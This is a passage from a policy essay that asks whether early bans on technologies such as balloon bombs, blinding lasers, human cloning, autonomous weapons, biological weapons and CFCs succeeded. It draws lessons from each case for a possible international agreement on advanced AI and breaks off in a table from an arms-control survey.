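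In February 1912 a member of Parliament asked whether the British government had tried to get bomb-throwing aircraft banned. In reply, the minister pointed to the 1907 declaration (Hansard, 1912). The declaration did not protect Britain from Germany, which had not signed it, and an Italian airman had already dropped bombs near Tripoli in 1911.

The first bomb to land on British soil fell on Dover on 24 December 1914. Kaiser Wilhelm II was reluctant to approve raids on London, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Zeppelin Menace*, but he did approve them. German airships killed about 557 people in Britain during the war. In London alone, airships and aeroplanes together killed 668, according to London Museum's *The First World War air raids on London*. Allied raids killed 746 German civilians. The 1907 conference had also extended an older rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover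 attack "by any means whatsoever", but the rule gave little protection because an attacker could claim that almost any city with troops or guns in it was defended.

A permanent ban in 1899 would probably not have saved these people. Under its own terms, it would have lapsed in August 1914, when Britain, which had not signed, entered the war. The same conference banned shells designed solely to spread poison gas, with no time limit. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders instead of shells, and soon both sides were firing gas shells.

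Royse concluded that no country in modern history had given up an effective weapon when doing so would put it at a disadvantage. The balloon case fits this conclusion well, as do recent events. The 1907 declaration is still formally in force because the third conference never met. Ukraine, which is not a party, has been sending cheap balloons with satellite positioning and explosives into Russia. In the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), an American military lawyer advises the United States to withdraw from the declaration so that it can use such weapons freely.

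Royse's rule is hard to refute because anyone can say afterwards that a weapon armies gave up was not really effective. A fair test would look at what armies thought of the weapon before the ban. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons and the ban on blinding lasers are possible exceptions to the rule.

### Blinding lasers

Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs when engineers began to develop portable ones that could destroy a person's retina. Sweden proposed a ban on using lasers against people in 1988 but found no support, according to an American legal memorandum reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross. By 1995 the weapons were close to deployment. In May of that year, Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American programmes with lasers that could apparently blind people, and at least five of the programmes had produced prototypes. The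 Chinese company Norinco exhibited a "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines and advertised that it could injure eyesight. The news agency IPS listed eight countries reported to be researching such weapons, though none was mass-producing them.

The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch reported that on 31 August 1995 the US approved a contract for 50 prototypes of the Laser Countermeasure System, which a soldier could clip to a rifle. The Pentagon then cancelled the weapon under pressure from human rights groups, after the Army had spent $23 million on it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. Officials announced the cancellation on 12 October, and the next day a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that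 cause excessive or indiscriminate harm.

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans countries from using lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. It took effect in July 1998 and has at least 109 parties. The United States promised to comply from the start and joined in 2009. The protocol does not ban developing or owning the weapons, and it provides no inspectors. It also permits blinding as a side effect of other military lasers, including those aimed at gunsights and binoculars.

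No army is publicly known to have used a laser designed to blind people in war since then. How much credit the protocol deserves depends on how much armies wanted the weapon. William Arkin, a military analyst who welcomed the ban in 1995, thought blinding lasers offered only a minor military benefit, which other weapons already provided, as Drollette (2014) recalls in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot that enemy instead. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on tactical lasers without fully fielding a system.

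Limited value only partly explains the cancellation, because a government that saw no use for the weapon would not have ordered 50 prototypes. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, John Gresham, an Army manager, blamed the cancellation on the "public stigma" of laser weapons. He insisted that the system was meant to disable optical equipment, not people. If so, the stigma stopped even a weapon that the Army thought it could justify. The country gave up a technology that it wanted and could have had, but it was responding to the campaign for a ban, since the protocol was not yet law.

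Armies also gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers, because they could keep every other kind. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes but appeared to be turning others into "dazzlers", which are supposed to blind only temporarily. Whether a laser blinds temporarily or permanently can depend on its power and its distance from the target, so an outsider would find it hard to prove what a given laser was designed to do.

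Some lawyers think the ban on blinding lasers was a mistake. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* finds it anomalous that a country may burn enemy soldiers with a laser but may not blind them. An earlier article in Just Security adds that medicine may one day restore sight and undermine the reason for the ban. The inconsistency is a weak argument against the protocol, which has probably saved some soldiers' sight with almost no military disadvantage. The article's wider warning that a ban on a named technology can rest on assumptions that go out of date applies better to the laws on cloning.

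### Cloning and editing human embryos

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of December 1990 made it a crime to clone a human being or to alter genes that a child would inherit, before anyone had done either. Britain also legislated on cloning in 1990, but legislators did not anticipate the method that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996. The British law forbade scientists to replace the nucleus of a cell in an embryo. The researchers who produced Dolly instead fused a cell from an adult sheep's udder with an unfertilised egg whose nucleus they had removed.

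In November 2001 an English court ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. Less than three weeks later, Parliament closed the gap with a new Act that made it a crime to place in a woman any embryo created other than by fertilisation, whatever the laboratory method. Higher courts later decided that the old Act had covered cloned embryos after all. The episode supports Brooks's advice to ban uses of a technology rather than particular techniques. It also shows that a parliament can quickly repair a poorly targeted early law when almost nobody wants to do what the law is meant to prevent.

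Dozens of countries passed similar bans after Dolly, but the United States never passed a federal one. The House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and again in 2003. Both bills failed in the Senate, where members all opposed cloning babies but disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The same dispute prevented a worldwide treaty, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. In 2002 a company linked to a religious movement that believes in extraterrestrials announced the birth of a cloned girl but never offered proof. Chinese scientists have cloned monkeys, but nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. This is true even in American states without a ban, so the laws cannot be the only reason people have held back.

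Editing embryos is a harder test of early bans because a cheap and fairly precise method has existed since 2012. The method, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen place so that a scientist can disable or change a gene. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations. A 1997 Council of Europe convention had already prohibited such changes. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, a few of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted them.

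In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter human cells. The fathers he recruited had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to protect the child from infection. A third edited child was born in 2019. Chinese guidelines forbade the experiment but set no criminal penalty, so a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China has since made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

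The authorities learned of the experiment too late to prevent it. Journalists found a record of the trial only after the twins had been born, and nobody might have noticed if the scientist had not wanted recognition. But his punishment and other scientists' condemnation seem to have discouraged imitators. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to implant edited embryos. The health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

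Investors have recently become interested in embryo editing. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company with about $30 million, had looked for countries that would allow it to work on edited embryos, including the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless its research showed that editing was safe. Another start-up, Origin Genomics in New York, is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes and hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*). If a firm can move to a country without a ban, and parents can travel there, bans elsewhere will delay the practice but may not stop it. Veloso's objection is therefore stronger here than it was for cloning, because some people now want to use the method and have the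 money to do so.

### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon can find and attack a target without a person approving the attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, began working for a ban in spring 2013, as *Handle With Care* (2022) recounts. Russell became one of its best-known scientific allies. In July 2015, four weeks after the Washington panel, he and other AI researchers published an open letter asking for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They predicted that such weapons would be feasible within years, and warned that the weapons would become cheap and common because, unlike atomic bombs, they can be built without rare materials.

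The forecast was accurate. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists cited in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) say that drones able to strike independently have reached a few battlefields but are not yet in wide use. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio link between pilot and drone, so a drone that can finish its attack without the link has an advantage. Demand for autonomous weapons has therefore grown while diplomats were discussing whether to ban them.

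They have also disagreed about what to forbid. A definition broad enough to cover a robot soldier can also cover missiles that home in on radar and guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out. Navies have used such guns for decades. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) therefore concentrates on weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. That excludes much of the older equipment, but it makes a breach harder to prove. Depending on its software, the same drone may or may not wait for a person's approval before attacking, and the wreckage will rarely show whether it did. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to their operator, but it's still unclear whether the drones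 chose any targets themselves.

In 2015 Human Rights Watch offered the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015) replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that the comparison ignored crucial differences. Later events have favoured Crootof's view. The protocol banned one narrow use of lasers and let armies keep the others, whereas autonomy could improve almost any weapon they own.

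The talks take place under the CCW, the same convention that produced the laser protocol. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by 2026. At the review conference in Geneva that November, about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting formal negotiations.

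According to Magnus Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that favours a treaty, the proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Its supporters gave up the word "protocol" to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still spoke of negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement, which is generous because Russia or the United States can block the instrument again in two years.

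Campaigners mostly blame the consensus rule, but the laser protocol passed under the same rule because the United States had changed its mind by then. Some campaigners want to write a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. A treaty among willing countries could come sooner and might stigmatize the weapons, but it would not bind the countries developing the most advanced ones. Its members might also leave if they felt threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

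### Demand, detection and clarity

The table separates cloning from embryo editing because demand for the two differs.

| Case | Demand for the technology | How easily others can detect a breach | Clarity of the forbidden act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons | Very low in 1899, high by 1914 | Easy once bombs fall | Clear | Lapsed, then lacked the main air powers |
| Blinding lasers | Moderate, with good substitutes | Hard before use, easier afterwards | Narrow, but depends on the designer's purpose | No known use in war |
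| Human cloning | Low | Hard during pregnancy, easy with DNA from child and donor | Very clear once laws covered every method | No confirmed birth |
| Embryo editing | Low but rising | Hard without the clinic's records | Clear | Three known children |
| Autonomous weapons | High | Very hard | Disputed | No ban |

Whether a ban held was more closely related to demand for the technology than to how clear the ban was or how easily breaches could be detected. The declaration on balloons was clear, and breaches would have been obvious, but the leading air powers abandoned it when they had aircraft worth using. The bans on blinding lasers and cloning have held with almost no inspection. Reliable detection seems to matter less when few people want to cheat. Clarity has also made agreement easier. Diplomats could describe a laser built to blind in one sentence, but after more than a decade of talks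 they have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

Five cases are too few to separate these influences. Demand is also easy to misjudge in hindsight, so spending before the ban is a better measure of demand. The laser protocol is the strongest evidence that an early ban can work, since the United States had paid for prototypes and was about to buy more, but the weapon it banned had substitutes. None of the four bans stopped a technology that the leading powers thought they needed, and there is no ban on autonomous weapons, which those powers do want.

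### Cloning as proof that humanity can hold back

People who want to stop the most dangerous AI research often cite cloning. The 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause, which Russell signed, said that society had halted other potentially catastrophic technologies, including human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. On this reading, scientists knew roughly how to clone a person and some would have become famous by trying, yet almost everywhere they held back for decades without a world government or a treaty that covered every country. That would answer Veloso's question about the whole world, because a shared belief that something is wrong can restrain people even where no law forbids it.

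Critics reply that cloning offered little profit or power, and that the bans mostly forbade something hardly anyone was going to do. A clone begins life as a baby, so a government that wanted copies of its best soldiers or scientists would have to wait about twenty years for them to grow up, and they would make their own choices. Most infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm instead. The procedure also failed so often in animals that any doctor who tried it on a woman risked miscarriages, severely disabled children and a ruined career.

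The reply is largely right, but it treats demand as fixed. Many people found in vitro fertilisation repugnant when the first child was born from it in 1978. Most governments allowed it, clinics improved it, and it has since produced more than ten million children. Human cloning might have found a market in the same way, as pet cloning has on a small scale. Early bans and public disgust kept money and talent out of human cloning, which helped keep the method unsafe and demand low. A law may therefore work best if it is passed before an industry exists.

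AI is already in use by companies, which earn money from each improvement in their systems, and by armies. A ban on superintelligence would require both to give up the next advance in a technology they already depend on, whereas bans on cloning did not require this of anyone.

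## Two worldwide bans, one without inspections and one with trade penalties

Almost every country has joined the treaty against biological weapons, and every country has joined the one against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Unlike the bans on cloning, both treaties made people give up something already in use. Armies gave up a weapon, and manufacturers gave up a profitable product. No world police force enforces either treaty, so they are a good test of Veloso's objection that a few countries obeying a rule cannot stop all the others.

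### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* counts 189 members, while SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190. Israel has never signed.

The treaty's first article, reproduced in NTI's *BTWC Text* (1972), bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban applies "whatever their origin or method of production", and the treaty has no list of forbidden germs. It therefore covers germs altered by splicing genes from different organisms, which biologists learned to do only around the time the treaty opened for signature. The British cloning law of 1990, by contrast, named a technique and did not cover the next one. But a rule about purpose works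 only if someone can find out what a laboratory is for, and the treaty provides no inspectors.

A member that suspects a breach can consult the other country or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the Council, as Russia can now. No member lodged a formal complaint until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine. The Council voted down Russia's request for an inquiry.

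The United States had already abandoned its biological weapons in 1969. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), American plants could by then produce 650 tons of agent a month, although President Nixon's announcement left the impression that the programme had never produced usable weapons. This is an exception to Royse's rule that countries do not give up effective weapons. But giving them up was easier for a country with nuclear weapons, and the treaty cannot have caused a decision made three years earlier.

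### The Soviet violation

The Soviet government instead decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a new programme based on genetic engineering, according to Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. In 1973 and 1974 Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. Davis estimates that it employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that military laboratories employed another 15,000. Biopreparat had 52 sites, though some were only workshops or garages, and civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. The programme prepared plague, anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons, and before 1985 it had missile warheads loaded with plague.

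The programme stayed hidden partly because it had civilian cover and partly because Western governments had largely stopped looking. Davis recalls that after 1972 they closed intelligence desks and transferred or retired the people who understood the subject. The treaty may therefore have made the members that obeyed it less safe in one respect, by leading them to believe the problem had gone away.

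In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and had more than 100 stray dogs and other animals killed, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. They refused to let independent scientists investigate. The United States suspected a violation but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible.

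The proof came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, one of its most senior managers, defected the following year. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* notes that outsiders did not know the programme's full size until the two men described it. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had broken the treaty. Under Vladimir Putin, officials went back to calling it purely defensive, and Zilinskas writes that all official records from the time remain secret.

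*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the treaty's failure to detect the programme to its lack of verification. This explanation is right but incomplete. Soviet governments of the time refused to admit foreign inspectors under arms treaties, so in 1972 the Soviet Union probably would not have signed a convention that required inspections.

Inspections might also have helped by convincing Soviet leaders that the United States was complying. Davis says these leaders did not believe the United States would be so foolish as to give up its biological weapons, and regarded the treaty as worthless paper. Without inspectors, the Americans had no convincing way to show that they had stopped. Zilinskas describes another motive, which inspections would not have removed. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and its scientists appealed to the military for help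 establishing genetic engineering in the country.

### Why biology is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can count kilograms of uranium, but a small sample of microbes can grow into a large one. A culture that doubles every hour grows about a millionfold in 20 hours. A government could destroy all but one vial of its stockpile before an inspection and regrow it afterwards.

Vaccine makers also use much the same tanks, nutrients and skills as weapon makers. Researchers even need the dangerous germ itself to test a vaccine. Often the main differences are the quantity of the germ and what the staff intend to do with it.

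Iraq took advantage of this overlap, according to Davis, by using equipment from nominally civilian plants to quickly build a factory for anthrax and botulinum toxin. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had much wider powers in Iraq than an ordinary treaty would give them, but they still needed four years to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons. Their best evidence was that Iraq could not account for tonnes of imported nutrients for growing bacteria. Biological weapons inspections can therefore work, but Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions and had little choice about letting inspectors in.

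BWC members spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations ended soon afterwards. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the draft would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts" at sites that countries did not have to declare. Wasil and colleagues report that American officials also worried about exposing companies' secrets. More intrusive inspections would have eased Mahley's concern but increased the risk to those secrets. Both objections were reasonable, and perhaps no protocol could have met both.

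Members reopened the subject in 2022 by creating a working group, which decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia have objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions, and that the American delegation raised questions in August about the phrase "legally-binding". By the end of that session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The high percentage does not mean inspections are close, because on verification they have mostly agreed on what future discussions might cover.

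They also still disagree about export controls. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

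Biological weapons have nevertheless not spread the way many people feared, and Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the treaty played a major part in this. The treaty probably helped, since even the Soviet Union hid its programme rather than defend it. But germs are slow, unpredictable weapons that can infect the attacker's own side, so many governments had little interest in them anyway.

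### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

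The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which mainly committed them to research and left specific limits to later agreements. Two months later, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts that the scientists first suspected their instruments, and that NASA's software had flagged satellite readings of the same loss as errors. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits.

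This is the best example so far of legislators acting on a scientific forecast. When they signed, researchers had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and most of the predicted harm was decades away. But the forecast rested on chemistry that laboratories could test, and each year's measurements could support or weaken it. The treaty still came thirteen years after the warning.

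The first limits were modest, requiring industrial countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries to the end of 1995. Poorer countries had until 2010. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds those who voted against it. The negotiators could therefore get around Collingridge's dilemma by starting with a weak rule while they knew little and strengthening it as they learned more, without one country being able to block them.

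### How the protocol brought everyone in

Relatively few companies made CFCs. The largest, the American firm DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply, but CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market, which the treaty then created.

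*Lessons from Ozone* says that industry resistance collapsed in two years. This slightly overstates the speed of the change, because DuPont accepted limits in 1986 but did not agree to stop production completely until 1988.

The United States also had good reason to act alone. An analysis based on Environmental Protection Agency figures estimated that the benefits to Americans, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, would be about 65 times the cost even if no other country joined. Few arms treaties give a country such a strong reason to act alone, because disarming alone usually makes it more vulnerable.

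Countries that might have stayed outside faced trade restrictions. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, then stop selling to them, and also stop importing products such as refrigerators that contained the gases. A simple example with invented numbers shows why this could bring in nearly everyone. Suppose staying out saves a country 3 units of money, and losing the affected trade with the whole world would cost it 10. If members account for a share *s* of that trade, the country should join when

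10 × *s* > 3

or once members make up more than 30 percent of the market. Each new member raises *s* for the countries still outside. Below 30 percent the threat is too weak to persuade anyone, so the treaty needed a large group from the start. It could not take effect until countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

The rules even affected Taiwan, which could not join because of its disputed status. The treaty let members waive the trade ban for non-members that followed its limits, and Taiwan cut its CFC use to protect its exports.

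Poorer countries objected that they had done little to cause the problem. In 1990 members created a fund to help these countries pay to switch to other chemicals, and China and India joined the treaty within the next two years. The fund is still needed because the treaty now covers more chemicals. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The treaty's own experts had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the package covers roughly 41 to 57 percent of that.

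### Results

Every country now belongs to the treaty, and members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-destroying substances. In 2022 the treaty's scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. In a 2009 NASA-led simulation where CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Production might not have grown so steadily without the treaty, since some countries would have restricted CFCs anyway, but the gap between the two projections is so large that the treaty almost certainly prevented great harm.

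The substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not deplete ozone but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 members extended the treaty to HFCs, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Almost all members have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The original negotiators did not need to foresee the harm from HFCs because their successors could amend the rules.

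### The hidden CFC-11

By 2010 nobody was supposed to be producing CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, for such uses. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked it, but those leaks should have slowly declined. Scientists can check this from the air, because

emissions = amount that breaks down + change in the amount in the air

The atmosphere held roughly 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and about a fiftieth of it, or 100,000 tonnes, broke down each year. If the total fell by 45,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released about 55,000. After 2012 the total began to fall more slowly. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes. Ageing foam could not easily explain a rise, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

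Stations in South Korea and Japan helped to find the source by recording bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced about 7,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year to that region, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. These emissions accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap.

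The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal producers. Global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2018, which returned them to roughly their level before the rise. Members imposed no trade penalties on China. Public evidence was enough to make the government act, largely because the illegal producers were small firms that it had no strong reason to protect.

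Detection still took more than five years and worked only where there were stations downwind. Scientists could not determine where the rest of the rise came from. Similar gaps remain in 2026. The Ozone Secretariat says the air contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for. In November members discussed new monitoring stations but could not agree on how to run them.

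### Which treaty advanced AI resembles

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that no country has withdrawn from either treaty. That record means much less for the BWC, because a member that can cheat undetected has no need to leave.

| | Biological weapons | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible producers | Any country with a vaccine industry | A limited number of chemical companies | A few companies now, perhaps many later |
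| Substitutes | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Other chemicals for nearly every use | Less capable AI for some uses |
| Visibility of cheating | Very low | High, after a delay | Large data centres are visible, but what they compute is not |
| Penalty for staying out | None | Lost trade with members | None yet |
| Military value | Limited for a nuclear power | Low | High |

The most encouraging similarity with CFCs is the small number of producers. Only a few companies can build the strongest AI, and most are in the United States or China. People disagree about how long this will last. Finke notes that better methods and data would keep improving AI even under a cap on the computing power used in training. A cap that restricted only a few companies at first might therefore have to tighten every year to keep many others from building dangerous systems.

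Substitutes are more of a problem, because people who bought refrigerators did not care which gas was inside, whereas people who pay for more capable AI want the capability itself. Supporters of a ban can answer that specialised systems could provide many of the benefits, in medicine for example, without being able to take power from humans, though nobody knows how much would be lost. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists alternative technologies among the conditions for the ozone treaty's success, along with scientific consensus and help with the costs. It warns that AI develops faster, involves more varied groups and has more immediate effects on competition.

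AI falls somewhere between the two in how hard a ban would be to verify. A large data centre is easier to find than a secret germ laboratory, but it can train a forbidden system on the same chips that serve ordinary customers, much as a vaccine plant can produce biological weapons. It also releases nothing like CFC-11 that a foreign station could measure to learn what it is computing. AMC Insights (2026) proposes monitoring electricity use and chip exports instead. It adds that inspectors would have to keep revising their methods because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the inspection rules for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997.

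The ozone treaty's penalties are the part governments could copy most directly. MIRI's *Summary* describes a draft treaty that would use sanctions and asset restrictions to stop others from developing superintelligence, and would allow targeted attacks on their facilities as a last resort. Trade penalties would work best on a holdout that depended on members for chips or markets, and less well on one that made its own chips and expected AI to give it a decisive advantage.

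The ozone comparison is weakest on military value. Armies used halons, another group of ozone-destroying chemicals, to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but they could keep drawing on stored supplies. They want AI for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons, so governments themselves might cheat. The Chinese government could close factories when foam makers broke the ozone rules, but the Soviet programme's managers worked for the government that had signed the treaty.

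## What studies of many treaties and technologies found

Supporters of early legislation can cite the ozone treaty, while opponents can cite the Soviet biological weapons programme or the British law that required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles. Some researchers have therefore examined dozens of treaties or technologies together. They still disagree about how often restraint works, largely because they choose different cases and define success differently.

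### The average effect of treaties

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a synthesis of the statistical research on treaties in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They looked for every quantitative study of the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

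The researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic so that they could compare outcomes as different as pollution and child labour. A Z-statistic is usually the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If a treaty appears to have cut pollution by 10 percent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, Z is 2, just enough to count as statistically significant. Four times as much data would typically halve the standard error and double Z, even though the treaty's effect would be the same. The method therefore shows how clearly researchers detected an effect, but is a poor guide to how much the effect mattered.

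Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently did what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Child labour fell under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade treaty, but rose under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face little penalty for breaking them. The finding on the children's convention may also be unreliable, because nearly every country has joined it and researchers have hardly any non-members for comparison.

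Outside trade and finance, enforcement through measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The ozone treaty, which has trade penalties, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none, fit this pattern. Trade treaties worked with or without formal penalties, perhaps because a country that breaks one can lose business anyway.

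The finding on enforcement is weaker than it looks, because governments accept penalties more readily when they already expect to comply. Stalin's government, for example, would not accept the penalties in the Baruch Plan. Adding sanctions to a treaty on advanced AI might therefore improve compliance, or it might drive away the countries that most need restraining. Poirier and Hoffman go too far when they conclude that treaties of this kind without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. An average across many treaties can hide a very successful one, and a few imprecise studies can miss a real effect.

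Political scientists were arguing about this selection problem, familiar from studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, long before 2022. Jana von Stein argued that treaties screen governments, attracting those that would have complied anyway. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. They are right that evidence of screening does not rule out a real effect.

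Treaties negotiated by fewer countries did better, and Poirier puts the favourable number at fewer than about five. An agreement among the few countries whose companies can build the strongest AI systems could be that small, though it would have to grow as others caught up. Researchers also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its entry into force. Poirier thinks the attention around negotiations may matter more than the later law. The American laser weapon fits this explanation, since the Pentagon cancelled it just before diplomats adopted the protocol. But some governments may sign because they have already decided to change course.

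The synthesis left out two-country treaties, so it offers little evidence about a deal between only the United States and China. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* finds that two-country defence agreements produce more cooperation when the partners have extensive ties to the same third countries. The United States and China share few close military partners, so this finding is discouraging for a deal between them.

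### Attempts at arms control

Scharre and Lamberth's (2022) survey of weapons agreements, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, has more hopeful results. It lists 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and counts an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used. Grouping the survey's verdicts gives the following totals.

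| Verdict | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly successful | 29 | Blinding lasers, expanding bullets, nuclear tests |
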